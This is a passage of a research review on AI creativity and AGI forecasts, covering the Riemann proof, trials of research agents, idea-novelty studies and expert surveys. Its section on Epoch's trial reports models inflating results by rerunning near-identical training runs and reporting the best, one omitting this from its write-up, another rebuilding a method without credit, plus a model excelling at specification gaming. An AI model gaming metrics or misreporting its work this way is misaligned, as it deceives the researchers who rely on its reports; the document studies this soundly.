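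Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be the "Move 37" moment for mathematics. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) points out that hundreds of earlier results assumed the hypothesis was true, and the proof confirms them all. Go professionals spent years studying AlphaGo's moves before they could use the ideas themselves. Number theorists are at the start of the same process, although they can ask the machine to simplify its own work.

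Some mathematicians would deny that the proof is a creative achievement in mathematics. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who compares it to inventing a helicopter that can reach the top of Everest, a triumph for helicopters that has nothing to do with mountaineering. This is the process view of creativity again, and it makes sense if the point of mathematics is the work of reaching a proof. It bears less on whether existing methods can produce new and valuable results, since the proof is valuable to everyone who had been assuming the hypothesis was true.

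### Who asks the questions

People posed all of these problems, most of them decades ago. Less than a week after the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI was incapable of genuine creativity, because no AI had independently come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis.

Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, replies that AI currently cannot meet this standard, almost by definition. A question gains that kind of prestige through a social process that takes years, and the best models have done independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. The history of the hypothesis supports this. Riemann mentioned it almost in passing in an 1859 paper on counting primes, and wrote that he had put aside the search for a proof after a few brief failed attempts because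 he did not need it for his purpose. It became the most famous problem in mathematics through generations of other people's work.

The reply explains why evidence of great AI questions would be missing even if machines could pose them, but it does not show that they can. That has to be judged from the questions programs have posed, and there are more of these than the objection implies.

In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote Graffiti, a program that proposed inequalities about networks. It kept a conjecture only if no network on file contradicted it and if it gave a tighter bound than every earlier conjecture for at least one of them. The second condition is a simple mechanical test of whether a conjecture adds anything. Graffiti conjectured that the average distance between two points in a connected network never exceeds the size of the largest group of points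 with no links among them. For three points in a row, the average distance is 4/3 and the largest such group has two points. Fan Chung proved this conjecture in 1988, and other mathematicians, including Erdős, also worked on Graffiti's conjectures.

The Ramanujan Machine, which a team at the Technion in Israel described in *Nature* in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as e and π by matching digits. One of its finds was

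e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …))).

Stopping the formula at the 6 gives 2.71875, and one more level gives 2.71833, close to the true value of e, 2.71828. The program could not prove the formula, so the proof was left to others. Its builders had chosen the constants and the shape of the formula.

People with no stake in the software thought both programs' questions were worth their time, which is a modest version of the test that the board game Yavalath passed when strangers bought it. None of these questions opened a new field, though, and in both cases a person had decided what kind of question to look for.

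The theorem Claude found in August comes closer to meeting the objection, and it fits Simon's account of how old problems lead to new ones. While working on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found a different result about primes. It was sceptical of the result at first, then volunteered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Nobody had asked for that theorem, but someone had asked for a much harder one in the same subject, so the step from the old question to the new result was short.

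The remaining difficulty is choosing among questions, since generating them is easy. Yates gives the example of a machine that proves that squaring an even number always gives a multiple of four, then that squaring a multiple of three gives a multiple of nine, and so on through ever larger numbers. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates concludes that judging which questions matter will be the scarce skill. Tao gave a reason why that skill is hard to train at a talk at Caltech in October. He called open problems lighthouses that guide exploration, and said that failed attempts can teach more than the solution. If a question's value lies in what those attempts teach, nobody can score the question when it is posed, and a system that learns from scores gets no signal. Such a system might instead learn this judgement from centuries of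 text about which questions proved fruitful. More direct evidence may come from the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau's new alliance of Chinese institutions, which listed conjecture generation among its aims in October.

### Where the check is slow or uninformative

Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability to solve the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, expects it to extend to "anything you can definitely test", in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. The two views partly agree, since in both the reach of existing methods depends on the quality of the test.

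The search for high-ranking elliptic curves shows that even a perfect test may not be enough. The curve y² = x³ − 2 passes through the point (3, 5). The tangent there meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), and repeating similar steps gives endlessly many points whose coordinates are fractions. Every such point on this curve comes from (3, 5), so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 32 needs 32 independent starting points, and a computer can quickly confirm that a given set is independent. Quanta Magazine's November article *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026.

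The searchers used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. It is still unknown whether ranks have a limit. The checker can confirm a good curve but doesn't explain why such curves exist, so a search can keep breaking the record without advancing the theory. This is a useful corrective to the impression left by the autumn's proofs, because AI has had striking success on some checkable tasks but only steady gains on others. Nobody seems able to predict which tasks will see striking success.

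Laboratory checks take weeks and cost money. On 24 November OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Researchers usually use specialised biology models for this. The proteins were meant to bind to chosen targets, as many drugs do. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11 percent of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

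At a success rate of one in nine, a laboratory that makes 40 such proteins can expect four or five that work, which makes the search practical. At the rate of one in 500 that Lenat reported for EURISKO's chip designs, it would probably find none. The result also counts toward the breadth claim, because general-purpose models did the work, although specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. People chose the targets, and binding is a measurable goal, so the experiment does not test whether a model would notice an unexpected property of a protein and change its aim.

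Google's AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini agents that the company announced in February 2025, has been tested on a question closer to an open scientific one. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how a certain family of genetic elements spreads between many species of bacteria. Their unpublished answer was that the elements attach themselves to tails taken from different viruses. Given the question, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first within two days. This was abduction, and no program could check the answer, but the team's own experiments supported it. However, *New Scientist* reported that the material given to the system included the team's 2023 paper, which already described the elements stealing tails from viruses. The match is fairly good evidence that the system can pick out the right explanation from material it is given,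 but much weaker evidence that it would have thought of the tails by itself.

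## Trials of open-ended research

When the AI co-scientist explained how genetic elements spread between bacteria, people had already chosen the question and run the experiments that could check its answer. A whole research project also requires deciding what to try, noticing when an approach is failing and judging whether the result is worth anything, and usually no program can make that last judgement. Several groups gave AI agents work of this kind in 2026, nearly all of it in AI research, because an agent can run those experiments without a laboratory. The findings seem to conflict. One model used its experiments better than human experts did, while other models failed at inventing a method and at writing a paper.

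### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark assigns eight scored tasks from AI development, such as choosing pretraining data or making a model resist adversarial prompts, so it does not test the ability to pick problems.

The model under test only describes experiments in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single high-end Nvidia chip and reports the results, so a model with good ideas isn't penalized for weak programming. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, paid them to read up beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

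The result is a multiplier, the ratio of the expert's computing time to the model's. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 across the tasks, at a cost of about $282 per attempt against $9,123 for an expert. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are few tasks and a model's multiplier can differ enormously between them. Still, the comparison favors the experts, since it sets the model's average over six attempts against the best of two or more experts.

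A multiplier measures speed, though, so once a model passes the expert's best score, further improvement does not raise the multiplier. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, measured against the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

People also handled noise better than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

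Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, which is closer to how research usually works. The multiplier of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the 0.54 figure is unfair to the model because the experts in the baseline could see their scores. Working without a score probably does hurt performance, but nobody knows how much it would have hurt the experts.

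Jaffe and Sherburn then used a language model with web access to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how new the idea was. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "Composed" ones combined published components in a way that did not appear in the literature, "Modified" ones changed the structure of a component, and "Invented" ones contained a component that nobody had published. None of the 540 was Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs.

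The experts' submissions were 20 percent Tuned, 72 percent Composed and 8 percent Modified, so the experts invented nothing either. The lack of inventions is therefore not clear evidence of the missing ability that critics describe. A task that takes 40 hours of computing on one chip may not reward invention. The human sample is also too small to support a firm conclusion, because two dozen attempts could easily contain no inventions even if experts produced one in every twenty.

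### Inventing a method

Epoch AI, a research group, set a task that did require a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, and told them to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, which comes from a 2026 paper that neither model had seen, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

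Epoch expressed each result as a share of SDPO's improvement over the existing technique. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of that improvement. A generous reading gives 35 percent, but Sol's method slowed training down, and the lower figure is based on scores after similar amounts of time. Sol also seems to have reached its result by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

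Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best. Training is noisy, so if the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the mean, and a useless change will look like progress. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. The best human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study had measured the same kind of noise so that they could discount it.

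This trial is weaker evidence about invention than the headline figure suggests, because a method needs good execution as well as a good idea. By the time Epoch wrote up the trial, developers had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 could not match the original score even when Epoch gave it the paper. If a model falls short even with the paper, poor execution must also explain some of its shortfall without the paper.

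The newer models also show how quickly such a test expires. The target must be more recent than the model's training data, so each new generation needs a new target. If a model has trained on material about the target, its failure is still evidence, as with Fable 5.1, but its success would show almost nothing about invention. The Einstein test has the same weakness, though its builders at least control the training cutoff.

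Other trials have used public contests. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models attempt it without internet access, including Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that no run produced a fundamentally new method. Such a method is possible in this contest. The evaluation group METR (2026) notes that Muon, a training technique that people contributed to the speedrun, was later used in large models such as Kimi K2. METR also warns that the record of agents' contributions includes only what worked, and that the ideas may have been in the agents' training data.

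Two trials hint at improvement between model generations, but their tasks and rules differ, so they don't establish a trend. On *ResearchGym* (February 2026), a benchmark that hides the core method of published papers, an agent based on GPT-5 beat the starting baseline in one of 15 runs. A later trial asked Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to train an image classifier to a set accuracy as fast as possible. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 reached the state of the art both in that task and in specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

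### How both results can be true

Suppose published techniques can be combined into a thousand sensible recipes for some task, and the best scores 80, while an unpublished technique would score 100. A researcher who finds the best recipe with half the usual number of experiments has a multiplier of 2, but choosing more skillfully among the thousand recipes can't raise the score above 80. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how quickly a model finds the best combination of published techniques, while Epoch asked for something outside those combinations.

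The line between the two is less clear in practice. SDPO joins two established ideas, training a model on its own outputs and reinforcement learning, and a strict judge might well have classified it as Modified. Its inventors found an unpublished variation that mattered. Choosing experiments better should also help a model find such variations, provided it proposes unusual candidates. The shares of Composed and Modified submissions did rise with the models' multipliers.

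Part of the conflict may also come from comparing different models. Epoch's trial did not include Opus 5.5. Opus 4.8, the main model in a trial of paper-writing agents, had a multiplier of only 0.84 on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, slightly below the experts.

### Questions without a score

In that trial, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data fed to a model that works with tables have drifted from the data it was built on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

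The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines without help. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, and the authors found them reasonable. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, synthetic or hand-picked data and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were not good enough, often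 for the reasons the human reviewers later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

This is close to what a critic of existing methods would predict, since the agents could criticise a plan but not replace it with a better one. But the agents also had no option of reporting that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them toward negative papers. The people involved disagree about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity, judged poorly or became locked into an early belief. Because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well as the AI reviewers.

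Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, since agents that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way, but it did not test a new question. The team's essay on the study, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, has a broader title than this sample supports. The logs are better evidence than the number of failures, since they show similar mistakes with two different models. The reviewers had methods of their own to defend and knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The team discloses this and has released the reviews so that others can check them.

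Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits might have held Fable 5 back in Epoch's trial.

Blind review removes the reviewers' bias but is a noisy test. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at the ICLR conference. The system writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the text. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The workshop was about negative results in deep learning, and workshops accept far more of their submissions than main conferences do. Sakana judged that none of the papers met the main conference's standard. The same year, another company, Intology, got a paper by its system Zochi into the main proceedings of the ACL language-technology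 conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. An agent can also produce papers cheaply. If each weak paper had a one in ten chance of acceptance, a company that submitted ten would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

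### Whether the ideas are new

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested research ideas separately from their execution. They had 49 language-technology researchers each write an idea on a set topic, and had an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. Experts who did not know the source rated the AI ideas as more novel (5.64 out of 10, against 4.84 for the human ideas) but slightly less feasible. The agent generated thousands of candidates per topic, of which only about 5 percent were distinct, and kept the best. The human contributors probably did not submit their best ideas to a study.

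A year later, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to assume that each of 50 AI-written research documents might be copied, and to look for the source. The experts found that 24 percent of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 14 to 37 percent.

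These findings are compatible. Someone who rates a proposal for novelty compares it with the work they remember, so a reworded version of an obscure paper will look new to them, though someone searching for the source may find it. Part of the AI advantage in the first study may therefore have come from the model being trained on more papers than its judges had read. Three quarters of the documents passed the search, but failing to find a source doesn't prove that an idea is original.

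Si's team also had people carry the ideas out. Forty-three researchers each spent more than 100 hours turning randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from a model, into short papers, which other experts reviewed. The ratings of the AI ideas dropped more than those of the human ideas, enough to reverse the ranking. An idea that reads well as a proposal can turn out to be vague or wrong once someone has to build it. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same problem when promising opening hypotheses led to poor papers.

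More recent benchmarks are designed to avoid relying on reviewers' impressions. Jaffe and Sherburn describe some that check whether a model's ideas match papers that later became influential. This guards against rewarding fluent nonsense, but it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody has tried yet.

### Research inside a company

The largest body of evidence comes from AI companies' own staff, who give agents real work every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates varied by kind of work and were 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

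These are estimates of how often agents finish assigned tasks. They provide little evidence about invention, and the mix of tasks may have shifted as researchers learned what agents were good at. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that high-level planning was still a rare use of agents in August.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they credited people with most of the key ideas. Staff in post-training and safety credited people with all of the main ones. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed solutions together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another pretraining researcher claimed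 better judgement than the agent about which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last. These researchers have a stake in the answer, but they were describing real work at full scale, which none of the outside trials could study.

If agents were already inventing better methods at a high rate, public records for algorithms should be falling faster. In August METR looked at seven such records, including those for the nanoGPT speedrun, the Stockfish chess program and the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication. Two included contributions from language models, but none showed a clear change of pace like the ones METR found in mathematics and in the discovery of software flaws.

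## Surveys, forecasts and the positions of leading researchers

Trials of today's agents can't show what the same methods will achieve in ten years, so people who argue about creative AGI also cite expert opinion. The figure they cite most comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society that surveyed its community for a March 2025 report. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent of respondents judged "scaling up current AI approaches" "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

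### What three quarters of respondents doubted

The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two thirds worked mainly in academia, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. People could skip topics, and slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, while 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76 percent figure is based on roughly 150 to 260 people who chose to answer. The answers also don't include probabilities, so one person's "unlikely" may mean a 5 percent chance and another's 35 percent.

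Scaling means building the same kind of system with more computing power, data and parameters. "Existing methods" covers much more, because it includes combining known techniques in ways nobody has tried. A researcher who expects AGI to come from a language model combined with search, a proof checker and a better memory could have answered "very unlikely" to the question about scaling, and many respondents may have had this kind of combination in mind. On a separate question, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning built on explicit rules and logic. Symbolic techniques are the oldest in AI and go back to the Logic Theorist, so researchers who want more of them have a reason to doubt scaling but need not think that AGI requires a new idea.

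The AAAI panel also named abilities that current systems lacked, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events. People disagree about whether these need new ideas or better engineering. The 76 percent figure doesn't help answer that question, and it isn't specifically about creativity.

AAAI followed the report with a video discussion of AGI, which AIhub announced in December 2025 in *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). Nobody appears to have repeated the scaling question in 2026. The nearest counterpart is the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly poll of a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts).

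The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll from April and May. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast was a 25 percent chance of this happening by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives overall chances of roughly 20, 40 and 60 percent by those dates.

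We can infer little from these dates about whether forecasters think existing methods are enough. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 may think that scaling will take that long, or that researchers will find a missing idea in the 2040s.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts of particular achievements are more useful, because events can prove them wrong. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when AI would be able to do various tasks. About 250 people gave estimates for each task. Each person gave three estimates, such as the number of years until the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. The team fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

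The table gives the year in which the averaged forecast reached a 50% probability, except in the last row, which comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). "Not established" means that no reliable source documents the achievement, though AI may still be capable of it.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | about 2030 | Not established |
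| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | by 2033 | Not established |
| Song that experienced listeners can't tell from a particular artist's new one | by 2028 | Not established |
| Machine-learning study good enough for a leading conference, from a one-sentence question | 2042 | Not established; reviewers rejected both papers in the 2026 trial |
| Publishable theorems, proved routinely, including choosing what to prove | 2045 | Proving: met in 2026. Choosing: not established |
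| Long-standing open problem in mathematics, solved without further human input | 2050 | Met in 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% by 2040 | Met in 2026 |

The mathematical results came about two decades earlier than forecast. The Riemann proof doesn't fit the wording about human input, since Levent Alpöge guided Claude, and the dispute over credit complicates the Navier–Stokes proof. But most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, and the release settled several decades-old open problems. The event in the 60 percent forecast did happen, so that forecast was not wrong in the same way, but an expert who had spread the 60 percent evenly over the fifteen years to 2040 would have given 2026 only a 4 percent chance.

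Grace's team worded the theorem milestone as routinely proving publishable theorems, "including generating the theorems to prove". AI now does the proving. Claude's unrequested result about prime numbers is one instance of AI also generating the theorem, but this is far from routine. The wider dispute is also about whether AI can pose problems as well as solve them.

The best evidence on fiction is still the blind comparison of fine-tuned models with trained writers, which used only short excerpts. Making the bestseller list also depends on publicity, so a well-written AI novel could miss it.

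The order of events was more surprising than the dates. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestseller about 15 years before it produced publishable mathematics and 20 years before it solved a famous open problem. That probably seemed natural when language models wrote fluent prose but made mistakes in arithmetic. Mathematics is easier for a model to practise than fiction, however, because a computer can check a proof but not a novel. The researchers seem to have given this little weight and judged difficulty by what models did badly at the time.

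Researchers' forecasts of when AI could write a bestseller had also moved back and forth. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in 2016 put it 33 years away, in 2049. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2034 from a 2019 survey, though it cites the earlier forecast as 2059. The Decoder reports about 2038 for the 2022 survey and about 2030 for 2023. The bestseller forecast moved earlier overall, but in the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that researchers had also assessed in 2016.

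Forecasters have also predicted advances too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The chess prediction came true in 1997, almost three decades late. Simon and Newell made this error despite their expert knowledge of the programs of their day.

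Short-range forecasts of measurable quantities have a better record. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters were about right on 2025's benchmark scores, though they underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention. The 2026 panel did less well on one benchmark question, which asked how long a software task AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the poll was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

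### How much the question shapes the answer

Grace's team asked about human-level AI in two ways. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the averaged forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Respondents even expected surgery to be fully automated later than the date by which machines would outperform people at every task.

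The form of the question also mattered. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away. Those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally because nobody knows which is more accurate. The headline date from such a survey can therefore shift by more than a decade depending on how the question is asked, and it is also uncertain whether respondents can predict the date at all.

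The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario that included AI writing novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. But the experts had estimated what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. If every expert were certain that 23 percent of panelists would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower, the average would be 23 percent even though every expert was sure that "rapid" would not be the most common choice. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed the wording of its report.

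One of Grace's questions does bear on scaling. Respondents estimated how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of each input. They thought slower falls in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and less research effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least, though the differences were modest. Researchers can consistently believe that computing power drove much of the last decade's progress and that more of it won't be enough for the next.

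### What leading researchers think is missing

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the choice between scaling and new approaches arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Two of OpenAI's founders have moved in opposite directions on it. In November 2023, Sam Altman told an audience in Cambridge that AGI would need another breakthrough beyond language models. In January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The next month he wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In between, OpenAI released its first models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, which may explain the change.

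Ilya Sutskever, who had made the case for text prediction in 2023, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research. He thinks models lack human-like generalisation, since they excel on tests and then fail at ordinary work, for instance by fixing one bug and bringing back another. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

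Dario Amodei, the most confident advocate of existing methods, thinks they lack nothing fundamental for AGI. Fortune quotes his earlier remark that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which would not be proved wrong if the year ended without AGI. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, where he explained his big blob of compute hypothesis, he had one reservation about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Critics of existing methods base their case on the same kind of work.

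In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that AGI was probably three to five years away, but that systems were still far from being able to invent Go or relativity. In March 2026 he wrote that world models, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools would together prove critical for AGI. All of these exist in some form. That June he told the news site Semafor that he still thought something was missing. Albergotti (2026), in *The link between AI for art and AI for science*, reports that finding the missing algorithmic piece may require an AI that understands the physical world, partly through training on pictures and video. Hassabis connects this to his neuroscience research. In 2007 he found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, also had trouble imagining new scenes, and he now describes imagination as a kind of simulation.

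The timeline is compatible with the list of missing pieces only if they all arrive on time. If AGI needs four independent breakthroughs, and each has a 70 percent chance of arriving within five years, the chance of getting all four in that time is 24 percent. The chance is higher if one discovery would supply several of them. Hassabis is better placed than most people to judge this, but a researcher who doesn't yet know what the last piece is can't have much evidence about when it will arrive.

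Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in February 2025 that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs". Since 2022 he has proposed a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every word or pixel. If it is shown a car approaching a corner, it should predict where the car will go and ignore how each leaf on the trees moves.

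Richard Sutton's objection to language models, as he told Patel in September 2025, is that they imitate what people say and have no goal of their own in the world, so they get no feedback from it on whether they were right. He proposes learning from reward, an old method that he thinks lacks good algorithms for learning continually. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, he and his colleagues showed that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they train on a long series of changing tasks.

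*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a related possibility, an "abstraction barrier", in which training on human concepts leaves a system unable to form new ones from raw data. Scaling might not overcome such a barrier, and a system limited in this way might also be unable to invent its own replacement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies this as a strong form of the sceptical position, in which people would have to make the next breakthrough.

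The evidence on François Chollet's view, that models need to compose new programs for unfamiliar tasks, has changed the fastest. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reported that leading models did much worse on the newer versions of his benchmark, and concluded that neither scaling nor new mechanisms alone would be enough. By November, a general-purpose model had scored 100 percent on the latest version. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from scale and how much from new training methods, so they don't refute the March conclusion.

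People also disagree about what counts as AGI. *Position* (2026) quotes a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig held that the language models of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Norvig was an outside contributor to the AGI chapter of the AAAI report. Someone who thinks AGI has arrived and someone still waiting for a machine that could invent Go may agree completely about what current systems can do.

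Fortune notes that predictions of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on computing hardware. The sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models, Chollet co-founded one that combines deep learning with program search, and Sutskever's company is a bet on research that others have missed. University researchers can't afford to train the largest models, so they may hope that ideas matter more than scale. These interests don't show that anyone is insincere, since people also start companies because of what they already believe, but they do make counting famous names on each side weak evidence.

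All these positions, except the plan by Chollet's foundation for a benchmark of invention, date from before the autumn's proofs. Some of these researchers may have changed their minds since, though the proofs give them less reason to do so than one might expect. Amodei was already confident about tasks that a computer can check. Hassabis was asking for new questions and concepts, but people posed the problems that the proofs solved. LeCun's remark was about scaling language models alone, while the systems behind the proofs also learned by trial and error.
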